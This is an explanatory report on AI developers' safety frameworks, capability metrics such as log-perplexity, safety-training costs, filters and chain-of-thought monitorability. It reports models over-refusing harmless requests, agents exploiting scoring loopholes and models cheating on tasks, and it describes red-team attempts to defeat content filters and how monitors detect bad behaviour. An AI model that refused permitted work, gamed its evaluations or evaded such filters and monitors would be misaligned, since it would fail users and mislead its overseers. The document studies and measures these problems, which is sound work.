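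In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also justified it by saying that the capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which left the risk neither clearly low nor clearly high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

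Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for a single company. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular risk reports. The Roadmap contains public goals, such as keeping central records of all important AI development work and using AI to search them for signs of misconduct. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, says they are "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It also says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet it. By April it reported that it had met two goals: launching a set of ambitious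 security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Neither achievement shows that a model became safer, and Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones.

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that adds significantly to certain risks. Each report must say whether Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. Anthropic must also disclose when it considers a risk high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are as dangerous.

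Outside review of these reports is compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. At least one reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must then see an almost complete text, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be financially independent of Anthropic that helps choose its board, can also request a review. In February Anthropic said that none of its models yet required one.

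The new policy is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a report is six months late, whereas the old duty to pause depended on Anthropic's own judgement that a model had crossed a threshold. But Anthropic has promised less, since it can publish a report on time that admits the risk is high and continue without pausing.

Critics replied that people had relied on the pledge. Some had gathered from conversations with Anthropic's staff that the company might change its policy as it learned which safeguards worked, but not that the pledge would hold only if competitors made similar ones. If Anthropic had stated that condition prominently in the first version, people would have known what they were relying on. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* did contain a related warning in a footnote, where the company reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival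 crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. A reader who relied on the main text could easily have missed it.

Anthropic answers that it always described the policy as a living document. That fairly answers anyone who expected the wording to stay the same, but it answers the complaint about timing less well. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the old policy's threshold for automated AI research. A requirement does little to restrain a company that removes it when it is about to apply, even if the company had good reasons.

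The argument against pausing alone is also much stronger for a pause of years than for one of weeks. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it decided in November to delay pretraining on its own. The policy does not require such a delay but allows it, since Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

GovAI raised the wider concern that other developers might respond by weakening their own commitments. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. If companies copy one another's promises, one company's removal of a promise may lead others to do the same.

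### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to lower its safety requirements in response to a competitor's release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must confirm that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards before it makes such a change. It must conclude that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, a condition The Decoder also noted. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

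There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, strict filters on another model stop fewer attacks and still turn away legitimate users. But a second unsafe model can add to the danger, because it may be better at a particular step of an attack or remain available after the first company has fixed its own.

Outsiders would struggle to check most of OpenAI's conditions. To judge whether the two models are comparable, they would need results from the same tests, run with similar effort. They can try to get round the filters on a public model, but they can't see how well its developer monitors accounts or how quickly it bans a dangerous user. The effect on overall risk is even harder to check, because it depends on how many attackers would use each model and how many would succeed anyway. Outsiders can readily observe only the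 announcement, and if none appears, they can't tell whether OpenAI has not used the exception or has used it without announcing it.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival does little to limit how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases a similar model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could cut its figure to 70% and still be ahead. If the competitor then pointed to OpenAI's change and dropped to 50%, OpenAI could go lower again. The only other limit is the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

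Google DeepMind took a looser approach in its February 2025 framework. It treated some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others followed. Meta's exception is part of its trigger, which applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. Once a rival releases a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model may no longer meet that condition, so Meta need not announce that it has relaxed anything.

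Instead, Anthropic now lists the situations in which it will hold itself to a strict standard. In one, shown in the table above, Anthropic is clearly ahead. In another, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic promises to match those competitors' overall level of safety and to delay its own work until it can.

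There is a large gap between these situations. For example, neither promise to delay applies if three companies have highly capable models and one of them has poor safeguards. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which commits it only to considering a pause. If it decides to proceed mainly because rivals pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and it must publish what it knows about competitors and how this affected its decision. Those steps would leave a record, but an outsider would still have to trust Anthropic's account of its rivals. The company concedes that it often will not have enough information to know which situation it is in.

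### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyses risks, what it does about them, and who is responsible. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

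Each criterion carries a weight. The researchers calculate that a company would score 54% overall if it copied the strongest practices among the twelve, but no company reached that figure. The four areas seem to count equally, because the best scores in each also average 54%.

| Area | Best practice combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
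| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

Company scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, whose framework at the time still included its pledge to pause. The large gap in governance suggests that companies could improve quickly there, since there are already known ways to set up audits and independent risk officers in established industries. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero.

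Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" instead of a measurable limit. Their plans for preventing loss of control over AI mostly described research they hoped to do. Most used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause, and left it unclear who could make or veto the decision.

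Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are expected in a young field. They also measured the frameworks against a standard that SaferAI had helped to draw up, so the differences between companies are more informative than the absolute scores. The scoring involved judgement, and it rewarded the presence of a commitment more than its quality. The main limitation is that the researchers assessed only text, and a company may do more than it has written down or ignore an impressive policy.

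Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company explains each change. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which makes its revisions easier to judge.

In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed tests. It also dropped a requirement to leave a sixfold safety margin before a threshold, saying its methods could not reliably measure the margin. Both explanations are plausible, but in each case the company relaxed a rule it had failed to meet in full.

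On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard that it first put into effect later that month. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it had to protect against, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that thefts by the few employees capable of stealing a model would not significantly affect the risks in question. To judge a change like this, a reader needs to compare its date with when the old rule would first have applied.

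Revisions can also make a framework stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers, and Google DeepMind added an earlier trigger that same month. OpenAI's 2025 revision made its framework stricter in one way and looser in another. OpenAI gave more attention to the risk of misaligned models in internal use, but, as Goldman and Kahn reported, it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

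### Rewriting a vague clause

OpenAI's promise not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk could be specific enough for outsiders to find it broken. A version for biological weapons might read as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

> Before we give anyone outside the company access to a new model, the laboratory named in Annex A will test it on 200 unpublished questions about making biological weapons. If the model answers more than 60% correctly, we will not release it until a second outside team has spent 400 hours trying to defeat its safeguards without obtaining a complete answer to any of 20 further questions. The Safety Advisory Group will decide whether we have met these conditions, and the chief executive may not overrule a finding that we have not met them. We will publish the results, and the dates of the tests and the decision, by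 the day of release. A competitor's release does not change these requirements. If we weaken this clause, the change will take effect 90 days after we publish it and will not apply to any model we have already begun to train.

The company would break this promise if it released a model without publishing the results or before making the decision. The outside teams could also contradict the company's account of their work. The promise's final sentence would be the hardest to check because companies seldom announce when they start training a model, so the company would have to publish that date too.

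A test defined this precisely in advance can miss new dangers or be stricter than the real risk requires, which is why Anthropic stopped relying on predefined tests in 2024. A model might score 55% on these questions and still help an attacker in a way nobody thought to test. So the company would also need a general duty to hold back a model when it finds a danger that the test misses. That duty would be much harder for outsiders to enforce, but its vagueness would not excuse the company from running the test.

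## Measuring capability: perplexity and its alternatives

The rewritten clause on biological weapons relies on a test for one danger. To make a promise about general capability, a developer needs a number that tracks a model's overall ability, including skills nobody has thought to test. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI proposed log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and published its own figures going back to GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the industry's urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

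### How log-perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. During pretraining it learns to give a probability to every token that could come next. The result is a base model, which developers then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. To score a base model, researchers run it on held-out text, which they kept out of its training, and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

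> log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n
>
> perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02, the negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 2.30, so the perplexity is 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

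Raschka reads OpenAI's chart as using natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning. GPT-4's score of about 0.91 would then mean a perplexity of about 2.48, compared with 1.88 if the chart used base-2 logarithms.

Dividing log-perplexity by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to bits per token, and dividing again by the average number of bytes per token gives bits per byte. A byte holds roughly one character of English or computer code. The table assumes four bytes per token, a round number for illustration and not a figure from OpenAI.

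| What OpenAI links to the score | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 | 0.33 |
| A later model: groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Expected: further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 0.98 to 1.01 | 0.25 |

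OpenAI describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a program can store text in less space by using short codes for tokens to which a model assigns high probability. Under the table's assumptions, a million bytes of code would shrink to about 41,000 bytes using GPT-4's predictions and about 34,000 using those of the model at 0.76.

A fall of 0.15 can matter because the average includes many tokens that any decent model gets right, such as a closing bracket. If 70% of the tokens were that easy, the whole difference would come from the other 30%, where the typical probability of the right answer would have risen from about 5% to 8%. A model can predict some of these harder tokens well only if it has inferred what the program is supposed to do.

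### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI measured its models on its own internal codebase, and said it chose this data because it relies on these numbers most. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) already describes predicting GPT-4's final loss (another name for log-perplexity) on the company's internal code, as part of an effort to forecast performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. This earlier use makes it unlikely that OpenAI picked the measure in 2026 because it made its results look good, although the exact test data may have changed since 2023.

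Such forecasts are possible because of scaling laws. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss falls along a predictable curve as developers increase a model's size, training data and computing power.

The capabilities that come with a given loss are much harder to predict. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve them one after another. The company admits that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at that loss. Extrapolating from recent progress, it expects more abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70, but it does not know what they will be.

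Thezvi accepts this history but questions whether lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics. Nearly everything about these models improves over time, so any two measures of progress will tend to correlate. Better evidence would come from comparing two models with the same later training but different perplexities, or from a capability that someone predicted from perplexity in advance. Without either, it is reasonable to expect surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, but the evidence for a limit at exactly that point is weak.

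*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the chart's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

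OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI doing the research, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The chart is not enough to confirm this. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help distinguish the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. This distinction matters for any limit. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, writing in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power alone because much of the acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

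Part of the bend could also come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Cotra and colleagues plot models by release date, so the line would also steepen if OpenAI began releasing models sooner after training them.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also distort the scores. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more text. If a model scores 0.91 with tokens that average four bytes, a model that predicts the whole text equally well with tokens that average 4.4 bytes would score 1.00.

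The newer tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so its tokens are probably longer. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its models improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the chart suggests, and the bend in 2026 is less sharp. The steep fall in 2026 would remain, unless the company changed tokenizers again.

### What perplexity leaves out

OpenAI lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure: scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, a score doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

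The third is the most serious for anyone who wants to limit capability. A model that reasons at length before it answers can do far more than one that doesn't, even if their base models have the same perplexity. The same is true of a model trained with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful work. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart, though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and later training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

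Because perplexity isn't tied to specific tasks, it is also a poor guide to particular dangers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who caution that a low score does not prove accuracy. If many people write the same mistake, a model that predicts their text well will predict the mistake too. A company whose model has low perplexity still has to test separately whether the model can help with a cyberattack. OpenAI responds that tests for known skills miss new ones, and that a fall in perplexity can be a sign to look for them.

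It is hard to say how much progress a given fall represents because the floor is unknown. No model can reach zero, since some of any codebase is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer gave a file. If the floor for OpenAI's data were 0.50, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37% of the removable error. If it were 0.65, the same fall would have removed 58%. OpenAI expects the measure to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small fall brings a larger gain in intelligence. A limit set on this measure might therefore permit a large gain in intelligence.

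Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game such a limit. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because it sets a concrete number. But a concrete rule may still fail to limit capability. They are sure, for example, that developers could build extremely capable models under a ban on the letter Z. They think a simple pause at today's perplexity would help, but less than other ways of slowing development.

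A developer now wants low perplexity, but if perplexity were used to limit capability, it would want its reported score to stay high while the model improved in other ways. It could use more of its computing power for reinforcement learning, or leave code that resembles the test data out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. A developer might also have innocent reasons for doing either.

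Outsiders would struggle to notice, because they don't have OpenAI's code and cannot rerun the test. Even if they used their own text, they would need the base model's probabilities, and customers normally get only the finished product. Keeping the test data secret does prevent other companies from training on it. Public text would be easier to check but would soon end up in training data.

### Comparing one company with another

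Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison so far. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Suleyman reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation data, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. He put the model in "the same ballpark" as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because both companies tested on the same text with the same tokenizer.

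The number gives outsiders a rough idea of Microsoft's position a year after it set up its superintelligence team. At the rate OpenAI's models improved in 2026, the gap between 0.819 and 0.76 is about four and a half months of progress. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Microsoft, since OpenAI's models could have learned from other code written in the same house style. It also covers only pretraining, so it does not show how Microsoft's finished products compare with OpenAI's.

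Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's data a special case. Other laboratories use different tokenizers, and he suggested that they might need to report bits per byte instead. This removes the effect of token length, because a text has the same number of bytes however a tokenizer divides it. In the earlier example, scores of 0.91 with four-byte tokens and 1.00 with 4.4-byte tokens both come to 0.33 bits per byte. But bits per byte does not correct for differences in the text itself. Code is more predictable than a novel, and one company's code may be more repetitive than another's. For a fair comparison, the laboratories would have to agree on test data that none of them had used in training.

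Anthropic replied to OpenAI on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Thezvi had thought that securities law might prevent Anthropic from publishing this until 14 December, when a quiet period after its share offering was due to end. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing AI would need to make up for them. He also stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which is where models learn much of their skill at science and programming.

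The direction of Anthropic's curve is useful even without a common test. Before Kaplan's reply, Thezvi had argued that comparisons between companies could wait, because the first thing to learn is how fast each company's own models are improving. To show this, a company only needs to keep its test data and tokenizer fixed, or say when it changes them.

### Benchmark indices

Kaplan sets Anthropic's loss alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number. A simple average would be misleading because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Epoch instead estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, using the relation

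> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because different benchmarks share some of the same models, Epoch can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

The index measures finished models, including gains from reasoning and later training, so it captures most of what perplexity leaves out. Outsiders can also check it more easily, because they can repeat many of the tests on a public model and recalculate the result. But the companies supply some scores themselves, and a model can score much higher with more computing time or better tools. A developer can also raise its score by training for the tests, or lower it by trying less hard to get the model's best performance.

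The index also needs a steady supply of harder tests. OpenAI notes that models had largely mastered GPT-3's benchmarks by the time of GPT-4. In Epoch's formula, a gain in capability that raises a(C − D) from 0 to 2 raises the expected score from 50% to 88%. An equal gain that raises a(C − D) from 4 to 6 raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%, and a few errors in the answer key could hide that difference.

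### Time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses capability as the length of a task. METR measures how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, most of them in software and research. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent that completes most ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and few of those that take a day has a horizon of about two hours. Because it fails half the time at that length, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean anyone can safely leave the agent alone for two hours.

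This is the easiest of the three measures to relate to real work, and METR can compare models from different companies on the same tasks. But the results depend on which tasks METR includes, and an agent that excels at tidy programming problems may do worse in a disorganised office. Agents can also find loopholes in the scoring, so METR has to check whether they did the work.

The main limit at present is a shortage of long tasks. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, evaluators can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. Adding multi-day tasks is expensive because a skilled person must spend several days on each one to establish how long it takes.

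| | Log-perplexity | Benchmark index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Direct only with the same text and a correction for tokenizers | Good, if testers use similar effort and tools | Good on METR's tasks, less certain for other work |
| Resistance to gaming | Hard to fake a low score on secret text; easier to raise capability without lowering the score | Weak where developers can train on the tests | Better for private tasks; agents may exploit the scoring |
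| Access needed | Test data and the base model's probabilities | A public model and the tests; some results come from companies | The model and METR's tasks; the developer's help if the model is unreleased |
| Current limit | Misses reasoning and later training | Older tests stop separating the best models | Too few very long tasks |

For most readers, an index is the best guide to how released models compare, while a time horizon is better for judging how much work an agent might do alone. Perplexity is most useful as an early warning, because a developer can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends. An index or a time horizon can miss what a model will be able to do after months of further training. But a developer that reports only perplexity could leave out most of the capability gained after pretraining.

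### Models the public has not seen

All three measures can understate how capable a developer's models are if it reports them only for released models. OpenAI's chart is more informative than most because it includes an internal model. Cotra and colleagues mark that model separately and leave it out of their trend line. Thezvi notes that it is a further step beyond GPT-6.2, the best named model on the chart.

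This omission matters more as models improve faster. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, its public figures are six months behind. At OpenAI's rate of progress before 2026, that lag would hide an improvement of about 0.01 in log-perplexity, but at the 2026 rate it would hide almost 0.08, about half the distance between GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematics results. Delaying a release for safety also makes the lag longer. While Anthropic was holding Mythos back, a chart of its released models would have understated the company's capability.

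A developer can correct this by giving the score of its best internal model and the date that model finished pretraining, though the figure would go out of date once a later training run produced a better model. METR examined Anthropic's pace of progress from inside the company, with access to information that no public chart provides.

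## Measuring safety and what it costs in capability

Making a model safer can lower its score on ordinary tasks, make it refuse harmless requests, increase the computing power it needs, or require a developer to run a weaker model whose reasoning is easier to follow. Researchers have found ways to measure each of these effects. The best measurements come from changing one safeguard and keeping everything else the same, but developers more often compare a new model with the previous one.

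### Lost performance after safety training

To measure what safety training does to a model's other abilities, researchers test the model, train it to be safer and test it again. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, writes the result as

> change = J(after) − J(before)

where J is the model's performance on reasoning tasks. If the change is negative, its size is the alignment tax. If it is zero or positive, there is no tax.

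In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on three 32-billion-parameter models that had already learned to reason at length. They trained each model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, each response was a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, each response contained long reasoning before the answer. They then measured each model's accuracy on mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions. The table gives the results for one of the models, s1.1.

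| Version | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

About ten minutes of training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but left the model less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by seven points. The SafeChain paper had reported that the method could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on all three tests they used.

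The loss also depended on the model. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only one point on a test of graduate-level science, and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points on the same test, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. That version of LIMO is behind the capability-safety frontier because the original was better on both measures.

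These figures probably overstate how much capability a careful developer would lose. The safety training used only harmful questions, although OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 that mixing in earlier training data greatly reduces the loss. DirectRefusal may also have taught the model to think briefly about everything. The measure of harm is broad as well. Huang and colleagues' example of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word.

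Later research has focused on the examples used in safety training. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little capability because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain reasoning, which therefore resembled the model's own. *ThinkSafe* (2026) extends this idea by having each model generate its own safety examples, and reports a favourable balance of safety and reasoning on models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches, including shortening the reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

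Researchers disagree about whether the tax can disappear. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and says the methods it reviewed still left a slight loss. The definition in *SAVeR²* leaves the question to experiment. That seems the better approach, because the loss in Huang's own results ranged from 1 to 31 points. Outsiders can run such experiments on models that anyone can download, but not on most commercial models, because developers do not release the versions from before safety training.

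### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests. To catch this, developers also test the model on legitimate requests that sound dangerous or touch on sensitive subjects, and report the two results together.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, charts both rates. OpenAI calls the result a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and is more helpful with legitimate ones. It also says Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or to attach needless, judgemental warnings to its answers. The card's text describes these gains but does not state either rate.

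OpenAI's choice of harmful requests may exaggerate the new model's safety relative to earlier models. It built the test from difficult conversations that its existing models had not handled well. Suppose two models each make mistakes in 5% of conversations, but in different ones. A test made from the first model's mistakes would make the second look much safer. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, but the selection can also distort the comparison between models.

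OpenAI also ran these tests without the finished product's filters and other safeguards, so the results don't show how often those filters block harmless requests. Astra can apply a stricter standard to users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, so a toxicologist flagged by mistake could have a much worse experience than the average rate suggests.

The card's biology results give some clearer numbers. OpenAI reports each score twice, once as measured and once with refusals counted as correct. It includes the second score to avoid underestimating what the model could do if someone got past its refusals, but the gap between the two scores also shows how often the model refused because of its safety training.

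| Test | Score as measured | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats (60 questions) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (322 questions) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 41.4% | 45.4% |

On the first test, the gap is equivalent to 16 of the 60 questions. Most of those refusals were presumably intended, since the questions concern steps in making a biological weapon. The four-point gap on published protocols is closer to over-refusal, because many biologists need that kind of help. OpenAI found that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of its biology tests. This is compatible with fewer needless refusals overall, but biologists may be getting less help while the average user gets more.

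### What filters cost

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on filters. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a written list of what is and isn't allowed, which it calls a constitution. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that the filters added 0.38 percentage points to the share of real conversations refused and 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

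In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that system at Anthropic and compared it with three newer designs. They paid people to try to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted a serious weakness whenever an attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
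|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as reported in 2025 | Measured differently | 0.38 points added | 23.7% of the model's running cost |
| Original design, rebuilt | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 (baseline) |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter if needed | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Reading the question and answer together made the filter harder to defeat but took 50% more computation. The researchers then eliminated most of that computation by running a small check on every conversation and sending only the suspicious ones to a stronger filter. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on numbers the main model already produces while writing its answer. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger filter.

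The compute figure of 3.5 is relative to the rebuilt filter, not to the model. If the rebuilt filter added the same 23.7% to the model's compute as the original did, the final system would add about 0.8%, but the paper does not give that figure. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement must have come from something other than the new design, perhaps a different threshold for refusing.

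The evidence that the final system is harder to defeat is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the rebuilt system's rate, the expected number would have been 3.7, but if discoveries were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and the payments to testers also changed between rounds. However, in an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found no attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions, whereas they found four on the rebuilt system.

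A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, sounds negligible to most customers, but it would matter more to a chemist if the refusals were concentrated in chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other filters did. Most traffic has nothing to do with science, so an average over all requests hides the higher rate of mistaken flags on scientific ones.

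### How monitorability works as a score

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor, usually another AI model, can detect bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations to measure it. In some, researchers make a controlled change, such as adding a hint to a question, and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, they use mathematics problems with only a few possible solutions and ask which one the model followed, or use tasks on which they can independently check whether the model cheated.

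OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same score, defines it as

> g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad runs the monitor catches. The true negative rate is the share of good runs it clears. If a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs and the monitor catches 40 of them, the true positive rate is 0.8. If the monitor also clears 855 of the 950 honest runs, the true negative rate is 0.9. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 95% of the runs, but its score would be 0 × 1 = 0.

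The score does not depend on how common cheating is, which makes models easier to compare but does not show how many alarms will be false. In this example, 95 of the monitor's 135 alarms are false, so if a person has to investigate each one, most of that work is wasted. The share of false alarms grows as cheating becomes rarer.

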